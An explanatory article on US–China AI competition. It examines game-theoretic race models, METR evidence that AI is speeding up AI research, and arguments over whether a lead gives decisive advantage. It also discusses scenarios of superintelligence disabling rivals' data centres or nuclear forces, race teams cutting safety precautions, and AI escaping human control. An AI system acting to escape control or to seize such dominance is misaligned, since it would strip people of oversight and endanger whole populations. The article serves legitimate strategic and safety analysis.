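# US–China competition in AI: winner-take-all race or shared gains?

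## What are the United States and China competing for in AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems that do work that used to need human thought, such as writing software, translating or reading a medical scan. The United States and China lead the field. Companies do most of the development in both countries, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the American side and Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the smaller DeepSeek on the Chinese side. Both governments see AI as a source of wealth and military strength, and politicians, executives and journalists usually call the rivalry a race.

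Writers disagree about whether the competition between the United States and China in AI has a set course, a finishing line or a winner, as a race does. They disagree partly because the word "race" covers at least five contests, and a country can be ahead in one and behind in another.

### Five contests under one name

The best-known contest is to build the most capable AI models. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers that computers adjust during training until the program performs its tasks well. The most capable models at a given time are called the frontier. American companies lead in building them, by "several months or more" according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Several American companies are aiming beyond the frontier, at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace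 human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the United States as "obsessed" with reaching AGI.

Training and running a frontier model takes electricity and data centres full of specialised chips, and Washington bans the sale of the most advanced American chips to China. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), which compares the two countries on seven dimensions, rates hardware as the clearest American advantage and energy as a growing Chinese one. American firms also have far more money to spend. The bank's analysts estimate that they spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese developers, plans to invest a little more than $53 billion over three years. But China has leverage over the supply chain through the critical minerals that hardware makers need, and JPMorganChase argues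 that this dependence has made Washington slow to retaliate in trade disputes.

The United States and China also compete over diffusion, the spread of a technology's use through an economy, because a model adds nothing to a country's output until people use it. JPMorganChase sees the main difference between their strategies as one of emphasis. The United States concentrates on the frontier, believing that the best models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China puts more weight on getting cheap and "good enough" models into factories, services and machines. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, similarly told a committee of Congress that the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D.*).

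The two countries also compete to sell models, chips and data centres abroad, which brings the supplier revenue and some say over technical standards. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The United States has its own partnership scheme, and in August a journalist asked China's foreign ministry about a report that Washington planned to tell members they could not also belong to duplicate schemes. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes Southeast Asia as a growing focus of both countries' search for partners.

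The armed forces and intelligence services also want AI, for both attack and defence. Much of this contest concerns software. JPMorganChase gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that found security flaws the best human experts had missed. Whoever has such a model can repair the flaws or exploit them. In March 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson responded to reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools with leading companies to search China's power grids and other networks for weaknesses (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). According to Brookings, China's own military and security agencies have long pursued AI for both attack and defence.

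These contests affect one another. A shortage of electricity limits how many chips a country can run, and therefore what models it can train. Wide use brings in revenue and data for building the next model. But different countries could win different contests. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which also counts five races but defines them slightly differently, gives the United States a narrow lead in the sprint for AGI and calls its position in the other four "far more precarious".

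### How the two governments describe it

The American government openly describes AI competition as a race. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published in July under the title "Winning the Race", says in its introduction that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and compares the effort to the space race against the Soviet Union. It says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits.

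The plan covers more than its title suggests. Its three parts deal with innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, and its measures range from faster permits for data centres to the export of American AI to allies. The government's summary calls for the most powerful systems in the world, but states that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth". It also sets the aim of "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment", which implies that rivals can gain from American advances.

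In *Beyond the Space Race*, Max Scott, a former American diplomat who later worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, thinks the comparison with space is misleading. The space race had recognisable milestones, such as reaching orbit or landing on the moon, whereas AI improves continuously and researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. Scott therefore sees no clear finishing line and rejects the "winner-takes-all" picture. His criticism applies more to the plan's title than to its text, since the size of an ecosystem is a matter of degree. It also does not rule out a point after which the country behind cannot recover, even if the competition has no finishing line.

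China's main statement of AI policy is about adoption. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which orders ministries and provinces to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and global cooperation. The State Council set targets for AI use in 2027 and 2030 and envisions an "intelligent economy" by 2035. Under global cooperation, it promises to treat AI as an "international public good" and to help poorer countries build their own AI abilities.

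Chinese officials object to the race metaphor. When asked in June 2026 about a contest between the two countries, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not belong to major countries, still less be "dominated by contest and rivalry" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*, 2026). In August, her colleague Lin Jian answered a question about rival partnerships with a call to "abandon the zero-sum mentality" (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026).

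Neither government's language is a reliable guide to what it believes. China trails at the frontier and cannot buy the best chips, so it has an obvious interest in calling AI a public good. It is also ambitious. A 2017 plan set the goal of becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and the 2025 policy calls for breakthroughs in chips and for the use of AI in "maintaining and shaping national security". In the United States, talk of a race helps companies that want data centres, power and light regulation. The sociologist Edemilson Paraná made this point in *Beijing Review*, a Chinese state weekly, citing OpenAI's claim that the United States "can and must win". *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026) adds that the metaphor can be self-fulfilling, because if each side assumes that restraint only lets the other get ahead, both will speed up.

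### The position in December 2026

American firms lead at the frontier, while Chinese firms make the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese companies. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to cheaper, open models. The two governments restrict each other's companies while continuing to talk. On 16 November, the Trump administration issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in third countries. President Trump left for Asia the same day, expecting to meet President Xi Jinping for the third time that year (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access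 to American AI technology*, 2026). Beijing has blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded AI company (The Star, *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance*, 2026). Yet in September the two sides agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They still differ over regulation. At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

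### Zero-sum, positive-sum and relative gains

Economists use the term "general-purpose technologies" for technologies like electricity that many sectors can use and that keep improving. Much of their value comes from what other people build on them. Electricity made money for power companies, but it also changed factories, homes and hospitals, even in countries that had no part in inventing it. The Chinese policy treats AI as a general-purpose technology, listing uses from crop breeding to elder care.

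A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain is the other's loss, as when two firms bid for a single contract. Trade is the usual example of a positive-sum situation, in which the total can grow and both sides may gain.

The five contests differ in how far one country's gain is the other's loss. Domestic adoption is close to purely positive-sum, because no Chinese patient is worse off when an American hospital adopts an AI system that reads scans. Each chip can be used in only one data centre, though factories can make more. Competition for export customers is partly zero-sum, because a ministry that builds on one country's system may not pay for another. Military use comes closest to zero-sum, since an army's strength matters largely in comparison with its opponent's.

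Scholars of international relations call that comparison relative gains, meaning what a country gains compared with its rival, as opposed to its absolute gains, meaning what it gains in itself. Suppose a new AI model adds 10 units to American wealth and 6 to Chinese wealth. Both countries have gained in absolute terms, but in relative terms the United States is up by 4 and China is down by 4. Relative gains between two countries always sum to zero, so a government that cares only about the gap will see a zero-sum contest even in an exchange that makes both countries richer. Most governments care about both kinds of gain, and how much weight they give to each matters a good deal.

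### Two small games

Game theorists study such situations with payoff tables. The simplest kind has two players with two choices each, and so four possible outcomes. Here, each country can either race or hold back by developing AI more slowly and carefully. In each cell below, the first number is what the United States gets and the second is what China gets. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

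| | Prisoner's dilemma: China holds back | Prisoner's dilemma: China races | Stag hunt: China holds back | Stag hunt: China races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The games differ only in that the 3s and 4s are swapped. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for the United States whatever China does. The United States gets 4 instead of 3 by racing if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

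When both countries race, neither can gain by changing its own choice alone, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual restraint is not, because either country could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing while the other holds back. A promise to hold back does not help unless breaking it carries a penalty.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a hare. In this game, restraint is the best reply to restraint, since it brings 4 and racing alone brings only 3, but racing is still the best reply to racing. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, a good one where both sides hold back and a bad one where both race, and trust decides between them. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth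 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice once *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice, because racing is worth exactly one unit more at every value of *p*.

Concern for relative gains can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country in the stag hunt subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 4 − 2 = 2 to each, while racing against a rival that holds back is worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Each country now does better by racing, whatever its rival does. With these numbers, the game changes once a country gives its rival's payoff more than a third of the weight of its own. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still face a prisoner's dilemma, because the game also depends on how much they care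 about relative gains.

### How much the second country gets, and how long a lead lasts

Neither table proves anything about AI until someone justifies the numbers. The lowest number, 1, is what a country gets when it holds back while its rival races. If know-how spreads and the country in second place can buy or copy most of what the leader invents, that payoff might be 3 instead. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a country would then have no reason to race against a racing rival, because racing brings 2 and letting the rival pay for the research brings 3. People who see the competition as winner-take-all would put this payoff at 1 or below, while those who expect shared gains would put it much higher.

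The length of the lead matters just as much. If an advance is worth 10 units a year to any country that uses it, then over ten years the leader collects 100 units, a follower that arrives six months later collects 95, and one that arrives five years later collects 50. A lead of a few months is therefore worth little, unless the leader can use those months to prevent the follower from ever getting the advance. JPMorganChase attributes a fear of this kind to the Biden administration, which it says assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China achieved it first.

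Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that rivals can and will replicate AGI, noting that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. That precedent shows how quickly a determined rival can catch up. But it is weaker as reassurance, because the United States let its monopoly lapse without trying to force the Soviet Union to stop, and nobody knows what a more ruthless leader could have done in those four years.

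## Why might the first country to build advanced AI take everything?

The nuclear monopoly made the United States the strongest country in the world, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. People who expect the AI race to have a single winner think the first country to build advanced AI would gain something more powerful than the bomb, early enough to keep everyone else from getting it. Such a lead would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), a paper by two philosophers who oppose racing, takes the term from Nick Bostrom, who defined it as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination". The paper notes that losing the race would be much less frightening without such an advantage, because the countries behind could still catch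 up.

The argument has four steps. Once AI can do much of the work of AI researchers, it speeds up AI progress. A country that reaches this point slightly before its rival then improves its AI faster, so its small lead grows. It turns this lead into weapons and wealth that the rival cannot match. Finally, it uses them to stop the rival from ever catching up, for instance by disabling its data centres.

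All four steps have to hold for the winner to take everything. Someone who thinks each is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole chain at 0.7⁴, or about 24%. That makes the outcome unlikely, but a government might still go to great lengths to avoid a one-in-four chance of permanent subordination.

### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential case for this view in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. He imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be overwhelming, and if AI improved fast enough, "a lead of mere months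 could be decisive". He thought the United States could lose, because China could build power stations faster and steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories.

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both hold that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as well as Zuckerberg's remark.

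The Trump administration's rhetoric about an AI race is stronger than its policy. *The Real AI Race*, by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, reports that in May 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, the second most powerful AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, a decision that Kahl, a former Pentagon official, discusses in his Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). A government that believed a few months' lead would decide everything would be unlikely to sell its rival chips it could use to catch up. The administration's actions fit a looser idea of winning, in which American firms stay ahead and sell more than their competitors.

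### What a six-month lead is worth

A six-month lead looks trivial if an advance is worth a fixed sum each year, but larger if capability keeps doubling. When capability doubles every *d* months, a leader who is *m* months ahead has 2^(*m*/*d*) times the follower's capability. One possible value for *d* is four months, which is how often the length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubled on the original plot of AI progress from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If capability doubles at that rate, a six-month lead gives the leader 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times the follower's capability. If it doubles only once a year, the same lead gives 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, times.

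Neither rate makes a small lead grow. A follower behind by a factor of 2.8 today will still be behind by 2.8 in five years if both sides keep doubling at the same pace. The factor grows only if the doubling speeds up, which is why the argument starts with AI doing AI research.

Suppose the leader and the follower both start at a level of 1. The leader's first doubling takes twelve months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The follower takes the same path six months later. These numbers are invented.

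| Months since the leader started | Leader's level | Follower's level | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 times |
| 23.25 | 32 | 3.7 | 8.7 times |

The follower is six months behind in every row, but the amount of progress made in six months keeps growing. Progress can't keep accelerating like this for long, and once it levels off, the follower catches up six months later. The leader's opportunity is the short period before that happens.

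The factor of 2.8 derived from METR's plot is a ratio of task lengths, not of power. METR measures how long people take to do a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. With a six-month lead, the leader's model might manage 28-hour tasks when the follower's manages 10-hour ones. That gives the leader little advantage on work that can be split into ten-hour pieces, but it could be decisive on work that can't be split. The measure also leaves out how many copies of a model a country can run.

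Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, but much valuable work does not. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, in METR's follow-up work, performance dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole. METR's November 2026 update to its plot included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

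### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from one American company, Anthropic. A small METR team spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining its internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a summary of the findings, reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain it.

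The figure of two is uncertain. METR's main calculation, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, puts progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The main estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than those of other companies.

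Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But Anthropic itself wrote in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, giving AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern.

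A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup in the researchers' work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

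Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experimental computing power. With the same computing power, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic employees informally report a figure of about twelve.

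Because progress grows with the square root of labour, a tenfold gain in labour does not bring a tenfold gain in progress. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, doubling the pace of discovery again would take four times as much labour. Whether the acceleration compounds therefore depends on how fast better AI can supply that labour. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the material that Anthropic removed. Judgement may be one bottleneck, because choosing a research direction requires it and the models did poorly on it.

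The evidence for a speed-up is strong enough to take this part of the argument seriously, and it surprised even people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But the idea that humans will lose control of the pace of research is still an extrapolation from about a year of data.

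### Would the follower fall further behind?

A speed-up widens the American lead only if American companies speed up more than Chinese ones. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead, measured in progress at the old pace, and only the leader speeds up. After a year at twice the old pace, its lead would be 18 months. At METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times the old pace, the lead would be about 11 months, and at the lowest estimate, 1.1 times, about 7. If both sides double their pace, the lead stays at six months of old-pace progress, but the follower can now cover that in three months. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show which of these cases applies.

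The distribution of chips is the best reason to expect the leader to pull away. Kahl estimates that American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms around 10%. Automated researchers and their experiments both need chips, so the American side could run far more of both. Any single company has a smaller advantage, because several American firms share that 70% and use part of it to serve customers.

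Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect the follower to keep up. Additional computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. A follower can also train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation, or steal the leader's model outright. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would keep out the best-resourced state attackers.

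Aschenbrenner agrees about theft, which is why he wants the laboratories locked down. He also thinks a country that stole an automated AI researcher and used it with less caution could overtake the company that built it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. But he thinks that, by default, other states will not be far behind the United States, and that their main constraint will be the computing power they have to adapt and run the systems. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

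The Asia Society critique adds that the gap between American and Chinese frontier models narrowed while Washington was tightening its export controls. Defenders of the winner-take-all view reply that such comparisons miss the models that companies have not released. This omission matters for Anthropic, at least. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate, but this argument fails once the internal models are included.

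Unreleased models add to the American lead only if American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese companies do. China's true lag equals the lag between released models, plus the time American companies hold models back, minus the time Chinese companies do. If the measured lag were three months and American companies held models for four months and Chinese companies for one, the true lag would be six months. If both held them for four months, the true lag would still be three. Evidence about Anthropic's unreleased models therefore covers only the American side of the comparison.

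The defenders also reply that automated research could break the old pattern of catching up. Until now, followers have learned from published papers, from staff who change jobs and from the outputs of models on sale. A company that kept its best models for its own research would close off some of these routes. Anthropic's redactions, which it described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", are a small sign of this. They are a reason to expect less knowledge spillover, the passage of know-how from leader to follower. They also show that Anthropic thinks its rivals could make good use of what they learned, so a leader would keep its advantage only if the secrecy held.

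### From better models to power

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If AI fits a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would give the same advantage.

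By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead equals only five years of ordinary military progress. Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of months could be decisive therefore depends on faster progress, such as an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a few months separate human-level systems from far superior ones. He suggests that the first superintelligences could then disable a rival's forces by hacking alone. The Gulf War also differs from a conflict between the United States and China because the coalition had already built its superior weapons and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

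Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrents too. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the RAND and Perry World House collection, thinks this is unlikely. An attacker would have to destroy every hidden submarine, mobile launcher and bomber at nearly the same time, or build an almost perfect defence. Either would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in advance. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons at random, cut its control systems off from outside networks, or even smuggle bombs into the attacker's country.

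Fearon uses North Korea to show that superiority may not help much. North Korea has 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of catastrophe, so a weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

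This is a strong argument that a lead of a few months would not give anyone world domination, because a US leader who was only 95% sure of destroying China's weapons would still be risking American cities. It does less to rule out smaller gains. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country seize or defend marginal territory, and that one side's sudden superiority in hacking could greatly strengthen its conventional forces in the short run. His countermeasures also take time, and he acknowledges that speed could matter in a conventional war. He is sceptical of arguments that credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow, since no policy could protect against every such power. But that does not rule out a weapon nobody has thought of yet.

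Even ordinary weapons take time to reach an army, because factories have to make them and soldiers have to learn to use them. The Asia Society critique gives an example from software, where delays ought to be shortest. Approving an AI model for the American military's most sensitive work can take more than twelve months, and recent reports suggest that planners of operations against Iran used a 20-month-old model. A country that was six months ahead but took twelve months to approve its models would field older ones than a rival that took three. In an emergency, though, a government might skip the approval process.

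A lead could also bring economic dominance. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could plausibly reach tens of per cent a year. If two economies started at the same size and one grew at 30% a year while the other grew at 3%, the first would be about ten times as large after ten years. But if the second also began growing at 30% just one year after the first, the first would stay about 26% larger. Economic dominance therefore depends on keeping the follower from using the same technology for many years.

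Kahl does not expect either country to dominate. He thinks the most plausible outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States leads in the most advanced models and services while China gains ground in selling cheaper technology abroad and putting AI into machines and factories. Kahl wrote this in January 2026, before METR's findings. Someone who expects research to accelerate sharply could reply that much better models would also design better robots and factories. Fearon's point that ideas take time to put into use counts against that reply, at least if the lead is only a matter of months.

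### Stopping the rival

Taking everything also means keeping the rival from catching up. Aschenbrenner proposes a milder course than conquest. He wants a US-led group of democracies to use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear non-proliferation. That precedent does not fit China well, because the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The treaty limited how many more countries acquired them but did not stop a determined great power.

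China would also have a chance to act first. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, Chinese military planners who believed the United States was close to superintelligence could either accept permanent subordination or attack American data centres, chip factories and laboratories with cyberweapons or limited strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point, and think sabotage or a strike could stop work at a data centre almost instantly. China would have more reason to interrupt American work if it became more convinced that the winner would take everything. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

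*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes that the United States lower the stakes by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever gets to AGI first. A country that can survive being second has less reason to race or to attack the country in front.

The leader also has to stay in control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion would make this harder, because people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes. If the system escaped human control, no country would hold the advantage. They admit that none of their objections is conclusive and claim only that the expected benefit of racing alone is modestly lower than its supporters think.

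Aschenbrenner shares the worry about control, which is why he wants a long lead. He suggests that a country might have to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its systems safe. A country six months ahead would use up its whole lead, and one two months ahead could not pause without falling behind. He thinks the difference between a two-year lead and a two-month lead could decide whether the transition goes safely. The Asia Society critique puts the American lead at the frontier at roughly two to three months.

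## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

A country that leads by two months and fears losing its lead can save time by testing its systems less. Whether it should depends on what it expects its rival to do. People who think restraint is hopeless usually assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Several groups of researchers have tried to check this by deriving the payoffs from assumptions about risk, speed and the value of coming first. In most of their models, the race is a prisoner's dilemma for some values of these factors and a stag hunt for others. In a stag hunt, each country does better by holding back if it expects the other to do the same. The disagreement is therefore about which values are realistic and what happens if both countries hold back.

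### Cutting corners to win

Much of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

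Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is small, the teams differ little in capability, and skimping on precautions can easily decide the race. At µ = 1, dropping all precautions gains a team as many points as the largest possible gap in capability.

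In the simplest version of the model, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. "Racing to the Precipice" described this as close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so taking the win from a rival gains it *se*. The expected benefit of cutting the corner is therefore ε*se*/µ. The cost comes in the cases where the team would have won anyway, because its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. Those cases have probability 1/*n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the benefit equals the cost:

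*se*/µ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity (*e* = 1), each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose full safety and the chance of disaster is zero. With five teams at full enmity, safety drops to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The case of two bitter enemies works like a prisoner's dilemma, except that each team chooses how much safety to keep instead of picking one of two options. If both took full precautions, each would have an even chance of a success worth 1, for an average payoff of 0.5. In equilibrium each averages only 0.25, because half of all victories end in disaster. Full precautions would not last because each team would gain by cutting its own safety slightly. At *e* = 0.5 this incentive disappears, even though both teams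 would still rather win than lose.

In this model, a team's enmity, *e*, reflects not only hatred but also how much it expects to benefit from a rival's AI. The more it expects to benefit, the lower its *e*, because 1 − *e* is the second team's payoff.

### Does it help to know how the rival is doing?

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more. Suppose two teams can see each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower stops trying to overtake once *s* − Δ is no larger than *s*(1 −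 *e*), so the highest safety level the leader can choose is *s* = Δ/*e*. Against a bitter enemy (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.4 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.4, while one that is 0.05 ahead takes almost no precautions.

There is also a case in between, where each team knows only its own capability. The weakest teams then take the largest risks. With two teams and full enmity, a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.3. The formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster for two teams:

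| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. When skill matters more (µ = 2) and the teams are bitter enemies, keeping their capabilities private is safer than sharing them. Sharing is safer when enmity is lower.

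This result depends on the strong assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also lets luck affect who wins. It calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory, and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Information has two opposing effects in this model, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart but cut corners when they discover they are close.

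*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of their article, gives the reasoning in more detail. In a noisy race, cutting corners improves the chance of winning only slightly, so most states that know where they stand take more precautions. Only those that are nearly level still take large risks. In the draft, public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive, and is often safer otherwise. The draft also considers the possibility that the loser's AI causes a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous, because laggards cut the most corners and each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions.

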